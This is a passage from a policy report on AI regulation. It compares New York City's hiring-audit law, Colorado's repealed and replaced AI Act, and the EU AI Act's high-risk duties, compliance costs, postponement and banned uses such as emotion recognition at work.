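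Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then led the agency, told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency had received few complaints about the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said it was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work, and she described its approach as education first.

In its reply to the Comptroller, the agency said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential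 violations the Comptroller had found.

Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller later concluded that the law does allow such investigations but that the agency seldom conducted them. If the Comptroller is right, the agency could question employers that say they are not covered, and the City Council would not have to change the law first.

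### Enforcement in 2026

Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) in January 2026 and adopted a tougher approach to enforcement. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (April 2026) describes actions against delivery platforms and employment agencies, including a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against one employment agency for charging job-seekers illegal fees. None of the actions it lists was brought under Local Law 144.

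The agency has since gained more capacity to examine software. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that the agency has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The firm advises companies to list the automated tools they use in hiring, the same advice DLA Piper gave after the Comptroller's audit. Companies that follow this advice will still decide for themselves which of the listed tools the law covers.

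## Colorado's high-risk law, repealed before it took effect

New York City's law makes employers publish an audit but does not regulate their internal arrangements. Colorado went further. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required companies to manage the risk that their AI discriminates, through a risk programme, yearly assessments and reports to the state's attorney general. In May 2026, before it took effect, the legislature voted to replace it with a law that drops nearly all of these internal duties and concentrates on companies' duties to the people their AI affects.

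### What the 2024 law would have required

SB 24-205 had one main tier, high-risk systems. These were systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. Such decisions concerned education, employment, financial services, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. For other AI systems, a company only had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious.

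The law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, describes the repealed law as modelled on the EU's risk-graded framework but with a narrower idea of risk. The high-risk duties addressed a single near-term harm, algorithmic discrimination, so a hiring tool that was equally inaccurate for all applicants would not have breached the duty of care. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

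An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. This test left employers less room for interpretation than New York's. A retailer that weighs its CV-sorting tool's score equally with the recruiter's opinion has no duties in New York City but would have had them in Colorado.

The law would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. Developers would also have had to give deployers documentation on the system's training data, limitations and how they had tested it for discrimination. A developer that learned its system had probably discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of.

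The retailer, as a deployer, would have had to:

- run a risk management programme that specified the principles, processes and staff it used to find and reduce discrimination,
- complete an impact assessment of the tool, repeat it at least once a year, and update it within 90 days of a substantial modification,
- review every year whether the tool was discriminating, and
- report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

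The law also required deployers to notify applicants, give reasons for a rejection, let applicants correct their data and offer an appeal. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. The attorney general could demand a company's assessments, but the public could not obtain them under the state's open records law.

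### How the law rewarded recognised standards

The law gave companies reason to follow a recognised standard such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A deployer's risk programme had to be reasonable in light of such a standard, the deployer's size and the systems it used. According to the legislature's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a deployer that had such a programme and met its other duties would have benefited from a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to show that it was careless despite its compliance.

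The second reason was a defence for companies that had broken the law but had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that otherwise complied with a recognised framework. For this defence, the law named the NIST framework and the ISO standard together, but it also accepted another framework at least as strict as the law itself.

A certificate was therefore not enough, since the company also had to find and correct the problem. This gave companies a reason to look for bias, which New York's law arguably discourages by making them publish poor results. But the incentive was mixed, because a company that discovered discrimination had to report it. The presumption and the defence also applied only in the attorney general's own cases, so if a rejected applicant sued under discrimination law, the company's findings could have counted against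 it.

### Two years from signature to replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024, but he wrote in a letter that he was concerned about its effect on the industry. The letter, quoted in CompliancePoint's *Colorado Enacts AI Consumer Protections*, encouraged legislators to re-examine the law before its duties began on 1 February 2026. For some time they agreed only to postpone that date, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In a special session in August 2025, they moved it to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to Werner (2024), *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*.

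On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok language model, sued the attorney general in federal court. It argued that the law restricted free speech, burdened commerce between states, was too vague and denied equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

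Three days later the court stopped enforcement with the agreement of all parties, according to the docket published with the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session and bars the attorney general from opening an investigation.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May (FastDemocracy, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the 2024 law's Senate sponsor, also sponsored the replacement. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Polis had asked for one two years earlier. EU legislators were postponing similar duties in the same months.

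The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals the 2024 law on 1 January 2027, when most of the new law also takes effect. The old duties were due to begin on 30 June 2026. Read literally, the 2024 law could apply between those dates, but the court order prevents the attorney general from enforcing it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the 2024 law as "never implemented".

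The new law may also take effect before the state can enforce it. The attorney general must first adopt detailed rules, and xAI then has 28 days to ask for an injunction. The docket showed no request by mid-November. Under the order, the attorney general can never pursue violations from before the fifteenth day after the court rules on that request. The new duties are due to start on 1 January 2027, but companies could break them for weeks or months without risking a case from the state.

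### The two laws compared

SB 26-189 replaces "high-risk" systems with automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The table compares the main duties.

| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | Dropped |
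| Impact assessment | Deployers, at least yearly | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Public summary of high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Documentation for deployers | Includes how the developer tested for discrimination | Uses, data categories, known limits and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
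| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the AI's contribution and the data used | The AI's role, within 30 days; more detail on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | On request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

In 2026, legislators removed the 2024 law's internal duties and kept its duties to the person affected in altered form. They weakened some of these, such as the notice, but made the human review more exact by defining it. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output.

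Duties to manage risk and duties to inform people uncover different problems. Suppose a Colorado retailer's tool selects 50% of male applicants for interview and 36% of female applicants. Under the 2024 law, the retailer's yearly review should have uncovered the gap. Under the new law, a rejected woman learns that software played a role, and she can correct her data and ask a person to reconsider, which may win her an interview. But if her data is accurate, nothing she receives has to reveal that the tool selects women at a lower rate, and the retailer has no duty to check for the gap.

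The new law does address one weakness of New York's law, because a rejected applicant in Colorado should find out within 30 days that software was involved in the decision.

Lawyers disagree about whether the new law covers more companies than the one it replaced. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* calls the new scope significantly narrower, while Goodwin argues that it reaches more companies and may have a lower threshold. The loss of an exemption for banks supports Goodwin's reading. It is less clear whether the threshold is lower, because an output now counts if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, but the 2024 wording already covered any output that assisted in a decision and could alter its outcome. The new law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, and it largely exempts hospitals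 except when they act as employers.

Companies will again judge for themselves whether they are covered. The attorney general can limit their discretion by rule, and the October 2026 draft rules include a presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. The US Chamber of Commerce has asked him to narrow that presumption (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

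### What companies built while they waited

Companies had about two years to prepare for the 2024 law, so some may have set up programmes and assessments before legislators removed the requirement. The evidence for this is legal advice rather than data. In *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the law firm Proskauer told employers to prepare as though the June 2026 date would hold, while watching for changes that might relieve them of the duties. An employer could follow that advice by doing anything from completing a full impact assessment to tracking the deadline.

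The law also left outsiders with little public information to measure. Companies did not have to publish their summaries until the duties began, and their impact assessments would have stayed confidential even then. To find out what companies built and what they kept, a researcher would need their internal records from before and after May 2026.

Goodwin expects liability to keep companies doing much of what the new law no longer requires. If somebody wins a discrimination case under state law over a decision that software influenced, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to their conduct. SB 26-189 voids contract clauses that shift one party's share to the other, so each has a reason to test the system and document the care it took. To explain a decision to a rejected applicant, a company must also know which tools it uses and what they do.

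This is plausible, but it is a law firm's prediction, and Goodwin gives no figures on what clients have done. The incentive also depends on people suing, and a company that expects bad results may prefer not to test. The new law drops the 2024 law's defence for companies that find and fix their own violations. Instead, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks it can be fixed. A company can therefore wait for the attorney general to find the problem, unless it breaks the law knowingly or repeatedly.

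### The arguments over repeal

The practical case for repeal was that compliance would be burdensome. When he signed the 2024 law, Polis criticised its "complex compliance regime", and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the risk management duties burdensome, though it doesn't estimate their cost. The law's breadth added to the burden, because a company would have had to run the same programme whether its tool made the final decision or only assisted, and across fields as different as lending and schooling.

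Critics also found the law vague, because a company could not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable care or a foreseeable risk. The recognised standards were supposed to help, but they describe a process and do not set an acceptable error rate. The new law also has vague terms, such as human review where "commercially reasonable", so some uncertainty remains after the repeal.

The U.S. Justice Department argued that the law violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law defined discrimination to include only unlawful disparities, so a gap between groups would not by itself have been a breach. The department replied that companies would have to judge which disparities were unlawful without a court's finding and, fearing liability, would adjust their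 systems until the gaps disappeared. No court has ruled on this argument. SB 26-189 drops both the definition and the exemption, which removes the argument's main target.

The case against repeal is that individual rights are a poor substitute for prevention. The 2024 law put the work of prevention on the company, which has the data on all applicants and can act before it rejects anyone. The new law relies more on rejected people to notice a problem, ask about it and persist, though each of them sees only one decision. The attorney general also loses the reports that would have shown where discrimination had occurred. In October 2026, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked for stronger rules under the new law.

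Business groups want the opposite. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, and complains that the state has not estimated the cost of compliance. The attorney general says he will first focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding. The request for more time might mean that companies built little for the 2024 law, or that what they built doesn't fit the new duties, but a business federation would ask for more time anyway.

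A small budget will probably also keep enforcement light. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new law's first budget year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases he has brought and how many companies failed to cure a violation in time.

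## The EU's high-risk tier and the companies preparing for it

The EU kept the internal duties for its high-risk tier but postponed them, whereas Colorado's legislators dropped most of theirs before their law took effect. The EU's duties will apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. No company has had to comply yet, so the evidence on this tier is about how companies are preparing.

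Suppose a software company with 50 employees sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a bank uses it to fill vacancies. The AI Act sets out what each company must do but rarely which staff must do it. Passador (2025) argues in *The EU AI Act's Silent Impact on Corporate Roles* that legislators treated the company as a single unit, although several specialists usually share responsibility within it. The job titles in this example are therefore typical choices rather than legal requirements.

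### Classifying the tool

Both companies start with an inventory of their AI systems. The software company's head of product can easily list the ones it sells. The bank's compliance officer has a harder task, because departments buy their own software and employees use general chatbots for all kinds of work. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking may be using AI for a high-risk purpose even if the bank never bought a hiring tool.

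The software company's lawyer then classifies the tool by its intended purpose, meaning the use the company describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say these descriptions should be consistent. If the terms of service exclude hiring but the advertisements show recruiters using the tool to rank applicants, it is still high-risk. A general-purpose product can also be high-risk if its maker does not clearly exclude high-risk uses.

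Under the draft EU guidelines, leaving the final decision to a human does not change a system's risk class, so a tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can override every ranking. In New York City, by contrast, an employer can avoid the hiring law by giving the software's score less weight.

A provider can nevertheless exempt a system whose use is on the Annex III list. Article 6(3) allows this if the system does one of four things:

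- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system needs to meet only one of the conditions to qualify for the exemption, and the provider does not have to separately assess whether it poses a significant risk. However, the European Commission wants companies to read the conditions narrowly. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work, reliability or health. The CV-ranking tool does this, so its maker cannot use the exemption.

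The table shows how the draft guidelines treat some other hiring software.

| Software | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants' answers in an online test | High-risk | Evaluates applicants |
| Searches websites and CV databases for suitable candidates | High-risk | Decides whom the recruiter sees |
| Files CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Does not affect selection |
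| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | Only confirms a fact |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised data | Exempt | Examines completed decisions |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Not on the list | Does not recruit or select anyone |
| Helps applicants to improve their own CVs | Not on the list | The employer does not control it |

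A small change in function can move a product into another risk tier. A program that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description is exempt. If the program chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because the choice can affect who gets the job.

The last step in classification is to identify the software company as the provider and the bank as the deployer. The bank would take on a provider's duties if it rebranded or substantially modified the tool, or if it changed the purpose of a general-purpose system, for example by setting up a chatbot to screen applicants. The bank's in-house lawyer would need to confirm that a project does none of these things before approving it.

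### What the software company must do

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a cycle that the provider repeats for as long as the tool is in use. A committee of the head of product, the lead engineer and the lawyer could run it. The committee first lists the ways the tool could harm applicants, in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, the tool might mark women down for career breaks, or a recruiter might read only the first ten names on the list.

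The committee then estimates how likely and how serious each harm is and chooses a remedy. The engineers test the tool against measures and thresholds they set in advance, such as a minimum selection rate for women relative to men. Because the Act sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, the committee decides whether it is acceptable.

Under Article 17, the company also needs a quality management system. A quality manager writes down how staff design, test and change the tool, how they handle data and report incidents, and who answers for each task. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, lets all small and medium-sized providers use a simplified version of this system, which was previously available only to microenterprises.

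Article 14 makes human oversight partly a matter of design. The lead designer has to ensure that recruiters can understand the tool's limits, interpret a ranking, override it and stop the system. Being able to override a ranking helps little if recruiters cannot tell why the tool put someone last. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

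The next step is the conformity assessment, which the provider carries out itself for hiring tools and most other uses in Annex III. The quality manager compares the tool and its documentation with the Act's requirements, a director signs a declaration of conformity, and the company registers the tool in the EU database. The AI Act does not require an independent auditor here, although New York's much lighter law does. The software company therefore classifies its own product, decides how much risk is acceptable and certifies the result.

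After the sale, the company's support staff collect information on how the tool performs for the bank and other customers, and the risk committee uses it in the next assessment. The company must normally report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination caused by the tool could be one.

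### What the bank must do

As the deployer, the bank has fewer duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the EU's official summary, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The head of recruitment could be responsible for the tool, trained recruiters could review its rankings, and the compliance officer could check that they do. According to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, banks keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

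The bank must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it also uses the tool to rank employees for promotion, its personnel department must inform them and their representatives first. National law can give workers stronger rights, so a bank with branches in several countries may need different procedures in each.

If the head of recruitment has reason to think the tool is discriminating, the bank must suspend use of the tool and inform the software company and the authority. But Article 26 contains no explicit duty to test for bias, so a bank that never compares groups of applicants may not find out. The Omnibus makes such testing easier by allowing deployers, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems.

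Some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems listed in points 5(b) and 5(c) of Annex III. Those points cover credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

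The bank therefore needs a fundamental-rights assessment for the software that scores its borrowers but not for the tool that ranks its job applicants. A city council using the same hiring tool would need an assessment for it. For the credit-scoring system, the head of lending and the compliance officer would describe how the bank uses it, whom it affects, what harm it could do, who oversees it and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. The bank would then notify the authority of the results. Data protection law may separately require an impact assessment for the hiring tool.

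Outsiders will learn less about the bank than about the software company. The tool will appear in the EU database, but Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-Risk AI* notes that only public-sector deployers must register their use. A rejected applicant could look up the product there but not see which private employers use it.

### Ways out of the tier

A company that finds these duties burdensome has reason to look for a way around them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. It describes three kinds: keeping a product outside the AI Act altogether, using one of the Act's exemptions, and moving a product or company into a category with lighter duties.

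In an example from another field, Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. Light trucks were subject to an import tax, so the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then took out the rear seats.

One method Yew and colleagues expect is a "human veneer". The maker of a hiring tool could add a human reviewer and then argue that the software only gives advice, so it lacks the autonomy that the Act's definition of an AI system requires. The risk to applicants might hardly change, because people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice. The Commission's draft guidelines, published a year later, leave little room for this argument, since their examples of high-risk systems include a ranking tool whose users can review and override its recommendations.

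The draft guidelines also cover products that companies split into parts. If one module extracts skills from CVs, a second compares them with the vacancy and a third sorts the results, the Commission treats the three as one system when their combined output influences the hiring decision. The same applies to AI agents that work together for a high-risk purpose.

So far these methods are mostly hypothetical. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies using them, which they attribute to the newness of the law. A successful attempt would also be hard for outsiders to detect.

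The EU's rules produce better records than New York's. A provider that uses Article 6(3) to exempt an AI system from the high-risk tier must document the system's purpose, the exemption condition it meets and why it does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in the EU database, where a bank's purchasing department can check it. Authorities can demand the written assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk requirements.

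But these records exist only for systems that the provider admits are on the Annex III list. If the software company decides that its product is not a recruitment tool, it does not have to register that decision. An authority looking for misclassified systems can start with the exemptions in the database, but it must find unregistered products another way.

Older products may also be exempt. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The draft guidelines give the date as 2 August 2026, when the duties were originally due to start. A company with an older tool has a reason to leave the design alone, even if a redesign would make the tool fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

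### How many systems are high-risk

The best-known attempt to classify companies' AI systems by risk is *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, published in March 2023 by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. The study covered 106 systems from ten business functions, such as marketing, purchasing and personnel. appliedAI drew them from public sources, through a library it had built in a government-funded project.

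appliedAI and several partner companies turned the draft law into four questions. They asked whether each example was an AI system, whether the law covered it, whether the law banned it and, if not, whether it was high-risk. The results were:

| Class | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases are classified. Nine of the ten personnel systems were high-risk and the tenth was unclear. In marketing and sales, 13 of the 14 systems were low-risk.

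Most of the uncertainty came from undefined terms. For example, the reviewers could not tell when software that recommends work to an employee is "allocating tasks", or whether a program that predicts machine failures is a safety component if it is not part of the machine. appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt, but it reported that, in discussions with the European institutions, most unclear cases could fall into the lower class.

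The study's 40% figure is best read as a measure of how unclear the 2021 and 2022 drafts of the Act were to practitioners. The study does not reliably describe companies' present position, though it is often taken to. The systems it reviewed were illustrative examples rather than a sample of what companies use. The reviewers also worked from those drafts, and the classification rules changed considerably before the Act became law.

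The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* is a larger study that uses the final text. It draws on public descriptions of 2,451 AI uses by 628 German start-ups. A language model classified the uses, and legal experts reviewed the results. Each start-up then received the class of its riskiest use. The researchers could not classify 69 start-ups, often because the class depended on how customers would use the product. Of the other 559, 25% were high-risk, 26% had only transparency duties and 48% were low-risk.

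The appliedAI Institute concludes that the high-risk share is well above the European Commission's 2021 estimate of 5% to 15%. However, the Commission estimated the share of applications, while the institute counted companies. The start-ups had about four uses each. If only 7% of uses were high-risk and they were spread at random, about a quarter of companies with four uses would have at least one. The institute's result therefore does not show that the Commission's estimate was wrong, but it matters to start-ups because a single high-risk product brings the full duties.

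Law firms disagree about whether companies more often overestimate or underestimate their exposure to the high-risk rules. Mondaq's *The EU's New High-Risk AI Rulebook* reports that many organisations assumed that any AI used in a listed area was high-risk. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* warns that many underestimate their exposure because they think only of regulated products. Neither supports its impression with figures, and both could be right about different clients. Overestimating may lead a company to give up a harmless tool, while underestimating may leave applicants without the protection the law intends.

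### What compliance costs

The most detailed cost estimate dates from 2021, three years before the Act was final. According to the appliedAI Institute, a study supporting the European Commission's impact assessment estimated the first-year cost for one product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees. For the software company in the example, assuming it has 20 customers, this would be about €11,000 to €16,000 per customer. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000, and of up to an added 17% of a system's development costs.

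These figures have been in dispute since they appeared. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft law, argued in 2021 that costs of this size would hurt small companies badly. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had contributed to the Commission's estimates, replied that the highest figures apply to companies that start with none of the required procedures.

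How much work a company must do to prepare therefore depends largely on the staff and procedures it already has. A bank already has risk managers, internal auditors and record-keeping rules, and can extend them to cover AI. A start-up that has never sold a regulated product may have to hire a consultant, write its first quality manual and train its engineers to follow it. Passador expects established companies to absorb the work more easily, and warns that it could deter new ones from entering the market.

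The size of the market also matters, because much of the compliance cost is fixed. The AI Act partly offsets this cost by giving a product the same risk class in every member state, so the provider does not need a new assessment for each country.

Small companies also get lower fees, simpler documentation and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out products under an authority's supervision. The appliedAI Institute considers it unclear how much money these measures will save. The 2021 estimates predate the simplified quality management that the Omnibus now offers all small and medium-sized providers, so the software company's cost may be lower than estimated.

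For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is the lower of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover. If the software company has a turnover of €5 million, the limit is €150,000, which is less than the estimated cost of complying for one year, so paying the fine might be cheaper. But an authority can also order a company to correct or withdraw its product, and banks are unlikely to buy a hiring tool without the required documents. For a small provider, the loss of customers may be a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

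### Why the EU postponed the duties

According to the Omnibus, the delay happened mainly because the technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. The European Union concluded that this had made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

The standards matter because the Act's own wording is general. European standards organisations are writing detailed specifications for duties such as risk management, and a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Without them, the software company has to work out what an adequate bias test or quality manual looks like, and it might have to redo the work when the standard appears.

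The Commission's guidance was also late. The classification guidelines were due by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026), but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists further guidance to come on risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale.

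The Omnibus, which set the new dates, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The European Commission had proposed it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. For the eight months after the proposal, companies had to decide whether to prepare for a deadline that legislators were trying to change.

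Because of the delay, applicants, borrowers and others affected by Annex III uses will wait 16 months longer for the law's safeguards, although discrimination and data protection law apply in the meantime. The delay also favours companies that did not prepare. A provider that finished its work by August 2026 paid for it well before a competitor that waited, and it may have to revise the work to fit the eventual standards.

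Still, keeping the old date might not have protected applicants better, because without standards and functioning authorities, companies might have produced documents that nobody could properly check. The case for the delay will be stronger if the standards and authorities are ready by December 2027. But the new dates in the Omnibus are fixed and don't depend on the standards being ready, and the standards could be late again.

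### What companies have changed so far

Most writing on how the high-risk tier changes companies is legal analysis or advice. Passador expects the tier to give new work to three kinds of staff whom studies of the Act often overlook. Board secretaries would bring AI into the board's procedures and make sure directors understand its risks. Compliance officers would run risk management, impact assessments and reporting to regulators. In-house lawyers would divide liability between the company and its suppliers, and deal with conflicts between different countries' laws.

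For the bank in the example, this could mean a yearly report on AI to the board's risk committee and a contract that requires the software company to share its test results. These arrangements are sensible, but Passador derives them from the law and does not measure how many companies have adopted them.

*Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability* (Ettinger, 2025), a master's dissertation, reports on 16 interviews in late 2024 with experts on generative AI and on enterprise architecture, the planning of a company's IT systems. The reported obstacles to wider use of generative AI in large organisations included poorly developed data governance and the difficulty of balancing innovation with compliance. Weak data governance would be a problem for the bank too, because it cannot control what goes into the hiring tool without knowing where its data comes from. But the interviews took place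 before any of the Act's duties applied, and a sample of 16 is too small to show how common the problem was.

Ettinger also cites a 2024 survey by SAP LeanIX, the planning-software vendor where he worked, which found that 80% of companies used generative AI but only 20% had a coherent governance framework for it. The gap is plausible, but the vendor benefits from reporting it, and the survey covered generative AI in general rather than high-risk systems.

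Some evidence suggests that the tier discouraged investment before it became law. In its 2023 study, appliedAI said vendors had told it that customers were very reluctant to use AI that might turn out to be high-risk. It also cited its 2022 survey of 113 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms, in which many companies rated the planned data governance and risk management requirements as difficult or very difficult. The vendors' remarks are second-hand, and start-ups that oppose a draft law have a reason to stress its difficulty.

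The later study of German start-ups found no clear difference in private investment between high-risk start-ups and those in lower classes. Investors may have judged the costs to be small, expected a delay or not known which class a start-up belonged to. The appliedAI Institute cautions that the comparison is purely descriptive. The comparison does not show how much the high-risk companies would have raised without the law, and some investors may have avoided the riskiest ideas before anyone founded a company on them.

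How companies responded to the postponement is also uncertain. Lawyers advised them to keep preparing. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* told clients that the extra time should not slow their preparations, and the National Law Review called it a mistake to treat the Omnibus as a general pause. This advice does not show what clients did, and law firms earn money from the preparations.

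The software company in the example could save money by waiting for the standards before writing its quality manual. The bank can draw up its inventory and train its recruiters without the standards, and it needs the inventory anyway to make sure it uses no prohibited AI. If companies behave this way, the postponement will have delayed formal risk and quality systems more than the basic work of finding out which AI a company uses and who is responsible for it.

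## The EU's banned uses, from emotion recognition at work to nudification apps

The AI Act's bans began applying to companies well before its duties for high-risk systems. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. A ninth, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026.

### How a ban differs from a duty

A company has to test a high-risk system, keep records and monitor the system for as long as it sells or uses it. A ban mostly requires one decision. Before building or buying a system, the company compares the system's purpose with the list in Article 5. If the purpose is on the list, the company drops the project, withdraws the product or removes the offending feature, because no amount of testing or human oversight makes a banned use lawful. The company has to repeat the check only when a product or its use changes.

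The eight bans from February 2025 cover:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm,
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause such harm,
- social scoring, meaning unfair treatment based on a general rating of someone's behaviour or character,
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone,
- building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras,
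- inferring emotions at work or in education,
- using biometric data to infer traits such as political opinions or sexual orientation, and
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, with limited exceptions.

Some of these bans mainly affect the police. The ban most likely to affect an ordinary employer is the one on inferring emotions at work.

### Inferring emotions at work

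The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A program that judges mood from the wording of emails falls outside the definition, because wording is not biometric data. If a call centre buys software that rates how angry or bored each speaker on a call sounds, it may not use the software on its staff. It may generally use the software on customers, but the system is then high-risk, and the call centre must tell callers about it under the transparency duties described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. The vendor could therefore keep selling the product in the EU if it removed the part that rates staff.

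The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes as narrow. Some safety tools don't need the exception because the Act does not count pain or fatigue as emotions. For example, a camera that detects when a lorry driver is drowsy is not an emotion recognition system.

Software that claims to detect aggression is a harder case. A warehouse operator might argue that it serves safety by preventing fights. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, urged the European Commission to reject that argument in its guidelines. EDRi considers a heart monitor legitimate medical equipment, but argues that aggression detection infers an emotion and cannot qualify as a health and safety tool. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines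 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively. An employer that relies on the safety exception in a borderline case therefore takes a legal risk, and a cautious one would not buy the software.

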